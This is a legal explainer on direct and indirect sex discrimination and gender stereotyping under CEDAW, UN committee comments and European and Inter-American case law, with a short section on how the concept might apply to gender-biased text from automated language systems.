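# Indirect gender discrimination in human rights law and automated language outputs

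## What is the difference between direct and indirect discrimination?

Human rights law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination against women. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of her sex, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule or practice that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, an employer may hire women and men on the same terms but offer the company pension only to full-time staff. If most of the part-time staff are women, most of the people excluded from the pension will be women, and the rule is indirectly discriminatory unless the employer can justify it.

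Direct and indirect discrimination claims require different comparisons. A woman whom the first employer rejects compares herself with a comparator, a man whom the employer hired or would have hired. The part-timer cannot do this, since a part-time man loses his pension too. She has to show that the rule disadvantages women as a group more than men. She does not have to show that anyone intended to harm her.

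### "Effect or purpose"

The main treaty on the subject is the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, or CEDAW. The United Nations adopted it in 1979, and 189 states have since joined. Article 1 defines discrimination as "any distinction, exclusion or restriction made on the basis of sex" with the "effect or purpose" of impairing or nullifying women's enjoyment of their human rights on an equal basis with men. The definition applies to women of any marital status and to every field of life.

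Because the definition says "effect or purpose", a discriminatory effect is enough by itself. If the treaty covered purpose alone, a woman would have to prove what an employer or a legislature intended, and the pension rule would not count as discrimination if whoever wrote it was thinking about payroll costs. A measure meant to hold women back is also discrimination, even if it fails. The Asia Pacific Forum's *Promoting and Protecting the Human Rights of Women and Girls*, a handbook for official human rights bodies, gives the same reading, under which a difference in treatment counts as discrimination whether or not it disadvantages women intentionally. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination had already used the phrase "purpose or effect" before CEDAW.

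However, Article 1 covers distinctions made on the basis of sex, and a rule about working hours distinguishes people by their hours. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, faced the same problem under that treaty's equality clause, Article 26, in an Austrian complaint decided in 2003. Austria's social insurance institutions had abolished a monthly household payment for their staff and raised the benefit for children, and a group of pensioners argued that the change harmed them more than people still at work. The Committee accepted that a neutral rule can breach Article 26 without any intent to discriminate. But it held that the harm is "based on" one of the listed grounds only if it falls exclusively or disproportionately on people of a particular sex, race or other status. The pensioners lost, partly because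 the change had also harmed working employees without children of the right age. On this reasoning, a disproportionate effect is what connects a neutral rule to sex, and a claimant who cannot show one has no indirect discrimination claim.

### How the UN committees define the two forms

Article 1 does not use the words "direct" or "indirect". The CEDAW Committee, the 23 independent experts who monitor the Convention, supplied these terms in its general recommendations, which are its published interpretations of the treaty. *General recommendation No. 25* (2004) defines indirect discrimination in a footnote, as something that may occur when laws, policies and programmes rest on criteria that seem gender-neutral but actually harm women. These measures may be "inadvertently modelled on male lifestyles" and so miss how women's lives differ from men's. The Committee attributed some of those differences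 to stereotyped expectations of women and others to women's general subordination.

In 2010 the Committee defined both terms together, in paragraph 16 of General recommendation No. 28. Direct discrimination is different treatment explicitly based on sex and gender differences. Indirect discrimination occurs when a law, policy, programme or practice appears neutral towards men and women but has a discriminatory effect on women because it does not address existing inequalities. The word "practice" was not in the 2004 list, and it covers what an organisation does habitually without having made it a policy. The 2010 wording is also clearer about the cause of the harm. A pension open only to full-time workers, for example, disadvantages women because men do less than half of the childcare, and a rule that ignores this can widen the existing gap.

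The Human Rights Committee's Covenant contains no definition of discrimination, so the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989) built one from the conventions on race and on women, with "purpose or effect" at its centre. It distinguishes discrimination in law from discrimination in fact and does not use the words direct and indirect. In it, the Committee criticises governments' reports for citing many constitutional provisions but including very little on what happened in practice. The definition protects all persons on any ground, so a man can rely on it, whereas CEDAW concerns discrimination against women. *General Comment No. 28* (2000), on equality between men and women, sets out duties rather than a sharper definition. States must act against discrimination by public and private agencies in all fields, and must take positive steps to empower women as well as protect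 them.

This looseness has drawn criticism. Petersen's *Implicit taxonomy of the equality jurisprudence of the UN Human Rights Committee* (2021) reviews the individual complaints on the Covenant's equality clauses and concludes that the Committee's doctrines are too vague to help resolve cases and that the Committee applies them inconsistently. The Austrian decision is clearer than this criticism suggests, but it does not set out a detailed test.

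The most usable definitions are in *General comment No. 16* (2005) by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty on work, health, education and similar rights. It defines direct discrimination as a difference in treatment that relies "directly and explicitly" on distinctions of sex and has no objective justification. It says indirect discrimination occurs when a law, policy or programme does not appear discriminatory but has a discriminatory effect in practice, for instance because women start from a worse position with respect to some opportunity or benefit.

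*General Comment No. 20* (2009) widened the definition of direct discrimination that the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had given in 2005. Under the wider definition, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated worse than a similarly placed person "for a reason related to a prohibited ground". It also includes harmful acts where there is no similarly placed person for comparison, as in the case of a pregnant woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when laws, policies or practices appear neutral but disproportionately affect a protected group. For example, a school that requires a birth certificate for enrolment may exclude children from ethnic minorities who never received one.

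The change from "explicitly" to "for a reason related to" matters more than it may seem to. An employer who passes over a young woman because he expects her to have children, and tells her that she was not quite the right fit, has drawn no explicit distinction at all. Read strictly, the 2005 wording would miss him. It is doubtful that the Committee meant it so strictly, because the paragraph just before has an example of this kind: steering women into low-level jobs on the assumption that they will give less time to their work than men. The 2009 wording catches him plainly. So a gender stereotype, a generalised belief about what women or men are like, can be the reason behind direct discrimination as well as part of the background that makes a neutral rule harmful. (CEDAW also has a separate duty on stereotypes, in Article 5.)

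### Formal and substantive equality

Under formal equality, a law or policy is equal if it treats men and women in the same neutral way. Substantive equality is equality in real conditions and results. In a 2005 comment, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that substantive equality concerns the effects of laws, policies and practices, which should relieve the disadvantage particular groups experience rather than maintain it.

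The pension rule satisfies formal equality because it treats all part-timers the same, male or female. A court that accepted only formal equality could stop there. If equality is a matter of real conditions, the court must also find out who ends up without a pension, and why. The ban on indirect discrimination follows from this substantive idea of equality, because without some commitment to equal conditions, nothing would be wrong with a rule that applies to everybody and happens to leave women poorer.

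The UN committees also accept that equality sometimes requires different treatment. The UN Human Rights Committee noted in 1989 that people can enjoy their rights equally without identical treatment in every case, and gave the Covenant's ban on executing pregnant women as one example. The CEDAW Committee went further, writing that treating women identically to men is not enough, that both biological and socially constructed differences must be considered, and that states will have to treat women and men differently in some circumstances. It said the goal includes women and men enjoying their rights in fairly equal numbers, having the same income levels and equal influence over decisions, and women being free from violence.

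Indirect discrimination is narrower than the absence of substantive equality. A claimant has to identify a rule or practice, and whoever is responsible can defend it by showing an adequate reason. Women in a country may earn much less than men even though no single rule is to blame. For such cases the CEDAW Committee relies on other tools, such as the quotas and targeted recruitment that Article 4 of the Convention permits until equality is achieved. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls this wider condition "systemic discrimination", which includes rules and practices as well as "predominant cultural attitudes" that put some groups at a relative disadvantage. States have to respond to systemic discrimination, but an individual woman would find it hard to bring a legal claim based on cultural attitudes alone.

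### Who is bound by what

These texts differ a good deal in legal force. Treaties bind the states that have joined them. A private company is not a party to CEDAW, and a woman cannot ordinarily sue one for breaching it. The treaty reaches companies through the state, which must pass and enforce laws against private discrimination. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a non-governmental body of judges and lawyers, summarised states' duties in a submission to the CEDAW Committee. States must respect equality by not discriminating themselves, directly or indirectly, protect it by taking due care to prevent discrimination by others, and fulfil it by taking active measures towards equality in fact. According to General comment No. 16, states must monitor and regulate non-state actors, and General Comment No. 20 includes private landlords and credit providers as examples of such actors.

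General recommendations and general comments interpret the treaties but are not binding by themselves. Article 21 of the Convention allows the CEDAW Committee to make recommendations but does not require states to follow them. They still carry weight because they are the considered view of the body that reviews each state's record, and courts cite them. The committees' decisions on individual complaints, like the Austrian one, also lack the force of a court judgment.

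A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds only the state that lost the case. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the Court's Grand Chamber found that the Czech state had discriminated against Roma children, whom its schools had placed in disproportionate numbers in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The case then passed to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, the governments' body that supervises compliance. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic*, the ministers were still asking in June 2009 for more information on how a 2005 school law was working in practice. Other states know, however, that the Court will probably reason the same way about them.

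A European Union directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state writes the rule into its own law. That national law binds private employers, and workers can enforce it in court. The definition that matters most in practice is in Directive 2006/54, on equal treatment of men and women at work. Under it, indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put persons of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary.

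### Where the idea came from

The modern concept of indirect discrimination comes from a case about race, the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965, according to the judgment, the company openly kept Black workers in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment title of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it began to require new staff outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having the high school diploma it already required. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them. Neither test measured the ability to learn any particular job. White employees who had joined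 before the diploma rule were working satisfactorily and winning promotions without a diploma.

The timing looks suspicious, but the Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose and upheld the requirements. The Supreme Court reversed without disputing that finding. It held that the Act prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intent is no defence. An employer who uses a requirement that excludes Black workers must show that it relates to job performance. American lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact. The Act also covers sex, so women could rely on the doctrine from the start. It aimed for less than the CEDAW Committee's equality of results, since the Court stressed that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications and wanted only to remove artificial and unnecessary barriers.

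Britain took the idea into its Sex Discrimination Act in 1975, and the European Court of Justice developed it in the 1980s in cases about part-time workers, which is why the part-time rule remains the textbook example. EU directives later turned the case law into a statutory definition. The European Court of Human Rights moved more slowly. It mentioned the effects of a measure in a 1968 case on language and schooling in Belgium, but its landmark judgment on indirect discrimination came in the Czech case of 2007, where the Grand Chamber reviewed both the UN committees' work and *Griggs*. The UN approach is partly independent of the American one, since states had agreed on "purpose or effect" in the race convention six years before *Griggs*. The terms "direct" and "indirect" discrimination, and the habit of testing apparently neutral rules by their results, came later.

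### Why automated text raises the question

A language system is software that produces text, such as a chatbot, translator or summariser. Everyone uses the same product, but its outputs can differ by gender even if the company behind it wrote no rule about women. The CEDAW Committee's *General recommendation No. 40* (2024) notes that AI systems tend to reflect and magnify gender bias, and that this appears in "discriminatory outputs". The system as a whole resembles the pension rule, because one neutral arrangement has uneven results. But if the software summarises two identical careers and describes the woman as supportive and the man as a leader, that looks more like less favourable treatment because of sex, which is direct discrimination. Which description fits depends on whether the "treatment" is the system or each text it produces. The committees had no reason to decide that, because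 they were writing about laws, policies and school enrolment.

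## How do courts decide that a neutral rule discriminates against women?

In European courts, the woman bringing the claim first identifies a neutral provision, criterion or practice and shows that it puts women at a particular disadvantage compared with men. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer or the state, which can either dispute the disadvantage or justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

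Karin Weber von Hartz worked as a sales assistant at the German department store chain Bilka from 1961 to 1976, part-time for the last four years. Bilka paid its pension to part-timers only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20, so she got nothing. She argued that the condition hurt women because they more often cut their hours to look after children. In *Bilka* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice held that excluding part-timers breaches the equal pay rule if it affects far more women than men, unless the employer has objective reasons unrelated to sex. Bilka argued that full-timers cost less and that part-timers would not work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court left the German courts to decide whether this justified the exclusion, which had to meet a real need of the business, be suitable for meeting it, and be necessary. The ruling did not go as far as Weber von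 Hartz wanted, since the Court also held that an employer need not design its pension scheme around its workers' family responsibilities.

The EU has since written the steps into Directive 2006/54, which defines indirect discrimination in Article 2(1) and covers the burden of proof in Article 19. The European Convention on Human Rights is less detailed. Its Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, so an applicant must first connect her complaint to one of them, such as property or family life. The European Court of Human Rights worked out the rest of the test case by case, borrowing openly from EU law.

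### What counts as a rule or practice

In most claims, courts can easily identify the neutral rule because it is written down. According to *Indirect discrimination*, a chapter of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, there must be some form of requirement that applies to everybody. One example is a Spanish pension law. Isabel Elbal Moreno had cleaned a block of flats for four hours a week for 18 years, and under the law's formula she would have needed 100 years of such work to earn a pension of 112.93 euros a month. At least 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women, and the EU court ruled against the law in 2012.

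Maurice Zarb Adami, a Maltese pharmacist, complained about a practice that no written rule required. Maltese law had made women and men equally liable for jury service since 1994, but the authorities kept the names they already had, and his stayed on the lists from 1971 to 2005. He served three times. When he ignored another summons in 1997, the court fined him 100 liri, about 240 euros. The 1996 lists had 4,298 men and 147 women, or about 3.2% of male voters and 0.1% of female voters, although women slightly outnumbered men on the electoral register. That year 174 men and five women actually served. In 1997 the lists grew to 7,503 men and 2,494 women, which was still three to one.

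In *Zarb Adami v. Malta* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation by six votes to one, holding that discrimination can result from a "de facto situation" as well as from legislation. The Maltese courts had rejected the applicant's claim, partly because he had not shown that anyone intended to discriminate. The applicant was a man, but the same test would apply to a woman.

In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination in a loosely defined practice. Nahide Opuz's husband beat her, drove his car into her and her mother, and on another occasion stabbed her seven times, for which a Turkish court gave him a small fine that he could pay in instalments. He later killed her mother. The authorities had dropped several of the earlier cases, partly because the women withdrew their complaints. Turkish law at the time made no explicit distinction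 between men and women in the enjoyment of rights, so the judges traced the discrimination to "the general attitude of the local authorities". Police treated domestic violence as a family matter and tried to persuade women to go home. Courts were slow to issue injunctions and reduced sentences on grounds of custom or honour.

The evidence came from reports by Amnesty International and the bar association of Diyarbakır, the city where Opuz lived, and the government had not challenged them. The Court accepted that the Turkish courts' passivity was unintentional, but still held unanimously that Turkey had discriminated against Opuz and her mother, in breach of Article 14 taken with the right to life and the ban on ill-treatment. It awarded Opuz 30,000 euros.

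How far this reasoning extends is unclear. In Malta, a police commissioner, two magistrates and a court registrar drew up the lists by a set procedure, so there was a single procedure to correct even though nobody had written down a preference for men. In Turkey, the practice consisted of many separate decisions by officials who need not have agreed on anything. The judges may have treated these decisions as one practice because lives were at stake, and because they read CEDAW and other international texts as treating a state's failure to protect women from violence as discrimination in itself. They probably would not do the same for a loose tendency in an employer's references, for example. English courts are stricter. In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), a disability case, the Court of Appeal held that a single decision is a practice only if it reflects how the organisation generally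 does things, or would do them if the situation arose again.

### How large the gap must be

In the Czech schools case, *D.H. and Others*, the disparity was so large that nobody needed a threshold for how large it had to be. According to 1999 figures for the town of Ostrava, 50.3% of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils, so a Roma child was about 28 times as likely to be in one. Disparities are rarely that large in cases about women and men.

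The usual reference point is a British case with a much smaller gap. In 1985 the government raised the time employees had to work before claiming unfair dismissal from one year to two. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after about 15 months, and a tribunal declined to hear their claims. They argued that fewer women than men stayed with one employer for two years. The High Court agreed that the rule affected more women, but found that the statistics did not prove a disproportionate effect. The Court of Appeal found that they did. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked the European Court of Justice for the legal test.

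In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that national courts must check whether a "considerably smaller percentage of women than men" can meet a rule's condition. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet the condition in that case.

| | Men | Women | Difference | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
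| Meet the two-year condition | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 points | 0.89 |
| Do not meet it | 22.6% | 31.1% | 8.5 points | 1.38 |

Both rows describe the same workforce, and the difference is 8.5 percentage points in each, but the ratio depends on whom one counts. The gap seems minor when comparing those who qualified, since women did so at 89% of the men's rate. It seems serious when comparing those left without protection, since women were 38% more likely than men to be among them. American enforcement agencies use the top row in a rule of thumb for hiring, under which they generally suspect disparate impact when one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The British rule would pass this test. Comparing failure rates, however, exaggerates small gaps. If 99% of men and 98% of women could meet a condition, women would be twice as likely to fail it, though it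 would exclude only one more woman than man in every hundred of each.

The European Court of Justice said that, on the face of it, the proportions did not show a considerably smaller percentage of women. It did not reject the claim, partly because its role in a reference of this kind is to interpret the law, while the national court decides the facts. It also had a figure for only one year, which can reflect chance or a temporary condition of the labour market. The two women had lost their jobs six years after the rule came in, and the Court left it to the British courts to decide which date mattered. It added that a smaller gap could also be enough to show disadvantage if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period.

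The House of Lords took that route in 2000. From 1985 to 1991, women had qualified at roughly nine-tenths the rate of men, and the Lords held by three to two that this gap over seven years was considerable. The two women still lost, because the Lords accepted the government's argument that a longer qualifying period would encourage employers to hire.

The wording of the law has since changed. A 1997 EU directive covered measures that disadvantage "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The 2006 directive requires a particular disadvantage and covers a rule that *would* cause one, so a claimant need not wait for the harm to appear in statistics. Courts still use statistics, but *Role of statistics and other data*, another chapter of the *Handbook*, notes that they do not appear to have set any strict threshold. A claimant could therefore argue that an 8.5-point gap is enough, with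 chances that depend on how long the gap has lasted and how good the data are.

Which people a court counts can matter as much as the size of the gap. KfH, a German dialysis provider, paid an overtime supplement only for hours beyond the full-time schedule, so a part-timer could work ten extra hours and get no supplement. Two part-time carers sued. About 85% of KfH's part-timers were women, but so were 68% of its full-timers, and the German court asked whether a rule could disadvantage women if most of the people it favoured were also women. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that it could. A claimant has to show that the rule disadvantages a significantly higher proportion of women than of men, but the better-treated group need not be mainly male. The disadvantage is clearer when women's and men's rates of part-time work are compared. Some 53% of the staff worked part-time and 77% of all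 staff were women, which means that about 58% of KfH's women and 35% of its men worked part-time. That gap of 23 points is nearly three times the one in *Seymour-Smith*.

### Who has to prove what

Gine Hoogendijk lost a Dutch disability benefit under a law that Parliament had passed to promote equality. The scheme began in 1976 and at first excluded married women because husbands were seen as the breadwinners. An EU directive forced a change, and married women could claim from 1980. To limit costs, the law that admitted them also required new claimants to have earned a minimum income in the year before they became disabled. Transitional provisions exempted men and single women who were disabled before 1979, but not married women. In 1988 a Dutch court held that these provisions discriminated against married women, and the legislature responded by applying the income condition to everyone,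 including people who had drawn the benefit for years. Hoogendijk had given up freelance work in 1964, two years after her wedding. The authorities assessed her incapacity at 80 to 100% and dated it to 1972. They stopped her payments on 1 July 1991.

A study by the Social Insurance Council, a Dutch public body, found that about 5,100 people lost the benefit in this way, roughly 3,300 women and 1,800 men. The government replied that the figures meant little unless it was also known how many men and how many single women had been without earnings. The objection had some merit, because women were about 65% of those who lost the benefit, and this shows a disadvantage only if they were less than 65% of those who had been receiving it.

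In *Hoogendijk v. the Netherlands* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that where undisputed official statistics give a prima facie indication that a neutral rule affects "a clearly higher percentage of women than men", the government has to show that the result comes from objective factors unrelated to sex. (Prima facie evidence is evidence strong enough to need an answer.) The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise find indirect discrimination extremely difficult to prove. The Dutch government offered no such factors, so the Court accepted that the income condition at issue had an indirectly discriminatory effect on married or divorced women who had become disabled when few wives earned an income.

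Two years later the Grand Chamber applied the same reasoning in the Czech case, with weaker numbers. The Ostrava figures came from questionnaires to head teachers, and the government dismissed them as subjective opinions. The European Court of Human Rights conceded that they might not be entirely reliable, but the government had no figures of its own, and reports by several international bodies reached similar conclusions. The judges held that statistics which appear "reliable and significant" on critical examination are enough to shift the burden of proof, and that a claimant can also prove indirect discrimination without statistics. They declined to examine the applicants' individual cases because the law as applied had harmed the Roma community disproportionately, so the children, as members of it, had necessarily suffered the same treatment. The vote was 13 to four and each applicant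 received 4,000 euros, according to Romea's *Grand Chamber Judgment D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*.

Under Article 19 of Directive 2006/54, a claimant in the EU has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was none. In 2019, the Court of Justice considered how much evidence a claimant needs at the start, in a case brought by Ms Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna. Austrian law let universities keep full-time staff on successive fixed-term contracts for six years and part-time staff for eight. The Court held that she did not have to produce specific statistics on the labour market concerned if she had no access to them or could get them only with great difficulty. This matters because employers usually hold those statistics.

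The law does not require statistics, but it is less certain whether a woman can win without them. In the successful European cases described here, somebody had numbers or a survey, and in Zarb Adami's case the government supplied part of that evidence. British tribunals have gone furthest in not requiring such evidence, but only on childcare. In *Dobson v North Cumbria* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals must accept without proof that women carry more of the childcare. This approach works only where everyone already accepts the underlying fact. The role of statistics is also unsettled at the EU Court of Justice. *Overtime pay for part-time workers in the EU and EEA* reports that the KfH ruling has raised wider questions about how national courts should combine qualitative and quantitative evidence.

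### When a disadvantage is justified

Hoogendijk won on the first three steps but lost on the last, because the judges accepted that the income condition served to end the exclusion of married women while keeping costs within acceptable limits. By a majority, they declared her complaint inadmissible without a full judgment. She put her loss at 78,085.91 euros by the time her old-age pension began.

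The EU court had already considered the same Dutch condition, and its reasoning was more careful than that of the European Court of Human Rights. In 1994 it held that budget savings could not justify a condition of this sort that affected far more women than men. In 1996 it accepted the condition because a state may choose to insure people against losing an income, and can then reasonably ask whether they had one. The European Court of Human Rights used that argument too, but it also treated cost control as a separate justification. That looks like a weak point in the decision, because almost any rule that takes a benefit away from women saves money. The old scheme had also excluded these women because they were wives, and many of them failed the new condition because, as wives of their generation, they had not been earning.

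Eleven years later, an Italian woman living in Switzerland won a case that resembles Hoogendijk's. Vita Maria di Trizio, a full-time shop assistant, had to stop work in 2002 because of back trouble and received a half disability benefit. In 2004 she had twins, and she told the insurance office that with her husband's pay she would need to work half-time. The office then switched her to the "combined method", which it used for people who divided their time between a job and the home. It rated her disability separately for each and averaged the two ratings. Her disability for housework was 44%. For paid work, the office compared what she could still earn in a suitable half-time job with what she would have earned half-time in good health, and found a loss of 10%. The average was 27%, below the 40% required for a benefit. A full-time housewife with the same disability would have qualified with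 the 44% rating. The Swiss Federal Court later adjusted di Trizio's figure to 34.5%, which was still below the threshold.

In 2009 the Swiss authorities applied the "combined method" of calculating disability to 4,168 people, of whom 4,045, or 97%, were women. In *Di Trizio v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights readily presumed indirect discrimination from these figures. It accepted the aim of insuring people against losing the ability to do what they would otherwise have done, but found the method disproportionate. In a 2015 report, the government itself had recorded the criticism that the method counted part-time work twice, once in the income comparison and again in the weighting. Other ways of calculating disability existed, and Swiss judges had also criticised this one. The Court found a violation by four votes to three. The dissenters thought that a claim about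 money did not belong under the right to family life, and Switzerland had never ratified the protocol that protects property. They did not argue that the method was fair to women.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile on their facts, since both concern a disability scheme that worked badly for women who had reduced or given up paid work. The judges applied a stricter test in 2016. In 2005 they had asked whether the Dutch choice was unreasonable, but in 2016 they said that only "very weighty reasons" could justify a difference of treatment between the sexes, and that this considerably narrowed the state's usual freedom in social policy. The case law does not settle which approach the next panel will take.

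Some arguments fail under either approach. Malta's government explained the imbalance in its jury lists by saying that jurors came from the economically active population, that women could claim exemption for family care, and that defence lawyers tended to object to female jurors. The European Court of Human Rights replied that these points explained, at most, how the imbalance arose, and did not show that it had a legitimate aim. The Czech government relied on psychological tests that every child took on equal terms. The judges saw a danger that the tests were biased, because the authorities had designed them for the majority population and had not interpreted the results with Roma children in mind. They held that a measure that may be biased cannot justify the difference it produces. The parents' signatures could not justify it either, because they were on a pre-printed form that gave no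 information about the alternatives.

States can generally justify a rule more easily than employers can. A company has to show a real need for it, as in *Bilka*, while a government has to show that it could reasonably consider its means suitable for a legitimate social aim. In *Seymour-Smith*, though, the EU judges warned that "mere generalisations" about encouraging recruitment would not be enough. When the case came back to London, Lord Nicholls said the government's burden was lighter than courts had previously thought, because governments must be able to govern. In the KfH case, the defence was that the overtime threshold discouraged managers from ordering extra hours and kept part-timers from doing better than full-timers. The Court of Justice accepted neither reason. A threshold set at full-time hours encourages managers to give part-timers extra work, because it makes that work cheaper.

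### Indirect discrimination outside the European courts

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has adopted much of this test. In 2000 Costa Rica's constitutional court annulled the decree that allowed in vitro fertilisation because it found that the procedure endangered embryos. The resulting ban applied to everybody. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court ruled for the 18 complainants. It found that the ban interfered with their private and family life and fell disproportionately on three groups: infertile people, those who could not afford treatment abroad, and women. It held that indirect discrimination needs no intent and that the burden of proof shifts, as in Europe.

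To find that the ban disadvantaged women, the judges relied on the fact that the treatment mainly concerns women's bodies, and on expert testimony that society tends to define women by motherhood and blame them for childlessness, rather than on a comparison of percentages. They said that they were recognising these stereotypes only to measure the effect of the ban, not endorsing them. This way of establishing disadvantage is more flexible than the European one, but less predictable, because there is no figure for a government to contest.

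The CEDAW Committee faced the same difficulty in *Nguyen v. the Netherlands* (2006), and its members disagreed. Dung Thi Thuy Nguyen worked part-time as an employee and also in her husband's business, and she paid into the insurance schemes for both. When she took maternity leave in 1999, a rule against combining benefits meant that she received the self-employed benefit only to the extent that it exceeded the employee one. The majority found no violation, because the Convention requires paid maternity leave or comparable benefits but does not specify full pay, and it leaves states some discretion. Three members thought the rule might be indirect discrimination, since it was probably mostly women who combined part-time employment with unpaid or half-paid work in a husband's firm. They assumed this and gave no figures showing how many women and men the rule affected.

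## When does a gender stereotype itself breach human rights law?

Courts and UN committees have found violations where officials acted on a gender stereotype and a particular person lost something as a result, such as a fair trial, parental leave or part of their compensation. The CEDAW Convention also obliges states to work against stereotypes even where there is no identifiable victim. The March 2026 draft of the CEDAW Committee's *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (2026) went well beyond the cases by treating every gender stereotype as a violation.

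### The duty to change stereotypes

The main provision, Article 5(a) of the Convention, requires states to take all appropriate measures "to modify the social and cultural patterns of conduct of men and women", so as to eliminate prejudices and practices that rest on the idea that either sex is inferior or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Article 5(b) adds that family education must present the upbringing of children as the common responsibility of both sexes. Article 10(c) requires states to eliminate from schools stereotyped concepts of men's and women's roles, in particular by revising textbooks and teaching methods. Article 2(f) requires states to change or abolish laws, customs and practices that discriminate against women. It does not mention stereotypes, but the Committee reads it together with Article 5(a) because many of those customs depend on beliefs about how women should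 live.

These duties work differently from the bans on direct and indirect discrimination. Suppose a state's school textbooks show every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman. A discrimination claim would probably fail, because boys and girls read the same books, so no girl can point to a boy whom the school treated better, and it would be very hard to prove that the books kept girls out of engineering. The state would still have to revise the books under Article 10(c), because that duty does not depend on a comparison. Textbooks are the closest thing in the Convention to automated text, since in both the possible harm comes from many small descriptions that hardly anyone would challenge one at a time.

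Like the rest of the Convention, however, these articles bind only states. Article 5 also requires states to take measures but not to achieve a particular result, so it is hard to say when a state has done too little. The Optional Protocol, a separate treaty, allows individual complaints to the Committee, but a woman who complains must claim to be the victim of a violation. A pupil who merely dislikes the textbooks has no obvious way to enforce the duty, although the Committee can raise the matter when it reviews the state's record.

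Advocates have pressed for a firmer duty to act against stereotypes. In its *Position Paper on Gender Stereotypes*, on behalf of 44 organisations and experts, the Dutch CEDAW Network interprets Article 2(e) and (f) as duties to respect, protect and fulfil women's rights with regard to stereotypes. Article 2(e) matters here because it covers discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise". The International Commission of Jurists asked the Committee to state explicitly that governments must act against stereotypes as well as refrain from discriminating. Article 5(a) already supports this, since modifying people's conduct requires a state to act.

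Some regional treaties contain similar duties, including the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention on violence against women and the African Union's Maputo Protocol on women's rights. The Americas' 1994 convention on violence against women, known as Belém do Pará, goes further in Article 6, which gives every woman an individual right to be valued and educated free of stereotyped patterns of behaviour.

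### Stereotypes and stereotyping

The UN human rights office's 2013 study, *Gender Stereotyping as a Human Rights Violation*, distinguishes gender stereotypes, which are beliefs, from gender stereotyping, which is the practice of ascribing stereotyped attributes or roles to an individual only because she is a woman or he is a man. "Mothers put their children before their work" is a stereotype. A manager who leaves a mother off the promotion list because of that belief is stereotyping her, even if it is true of most mothers.

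The study also distinguishes harmful stereotypes from wrongful stereotyping. A stereotype is harmful when it limits people's capacity to develop their abilities, pursue careers or make choices about their lives. Stereotyping is legally wrongful when it results in a violation of a human right. Under this distinction, most stereotypes do not breach the law by themselves, and a claimant has to connect the belief to something a state did or failed to do.

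The study's author, the Australian lawyer Simone Cusack, had worked out much of this with the Canadian law professor Rebecca Cook in *Gender Stereotyping* (2010). Cook and Cusack argue that lawyers should first name the stereotype, because a court that does not notice an assumption cannot test it. Lawyers should then identify the harm by asking whether the stereotype denies a woman a benefit, imposes a burden on her, or degrades or marginalises her. To decide whether the result is discrimination, Cook and Cusack ask whether a law or practice made a distinction based on the stereotype, whether this impaired the woman's equal rights, and whether it was justified.

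The method can be applied to the career summaries that call the man a leader and the woman supportive. The stereotype is that men direct and women help. If an employer reads the summaries and interviews only the man, the woman has lost a benefit. If no one uses the summaries, the remaining harm is that the text diminishes her, which is much harder to establish, partly because "supportive" is a compliment.

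### How stereotypes have decided cases

Karen Vertido was executive director of the Chamber of Commerce in Davao City, in the Philippines. In 1996 she reported that the Chamber's former president had offered her a lift home, driven her to a motel and raped her. The case stayed in the trial court for about eight years before the judge acquitted him in 2005. The judge started from the maxim that a rape charge is easy to make and hard for an innocent man to disprove. She doubted Vertido's account because Vertido had not taken what looked like chances to escape, and she did not believe that a man in his sixties could have completed the act while the woman resisted.

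In *Vertido v. Philippines* (2010), the CEDAW Committee examined how the judge had assessed the evidence, without deciding whether the man Vertido accused of rape was guilty. It found that the judge had measured Vertido against an "ideal victim" who behaves as a judge expects. It said that courts must not create inflexible standards of what women should do when someone attacks them, and held that the Philippines had breached Articles 2 and 5(a). The Committee reached this conclusion without asking how the court would have treated a man who reported a rape.

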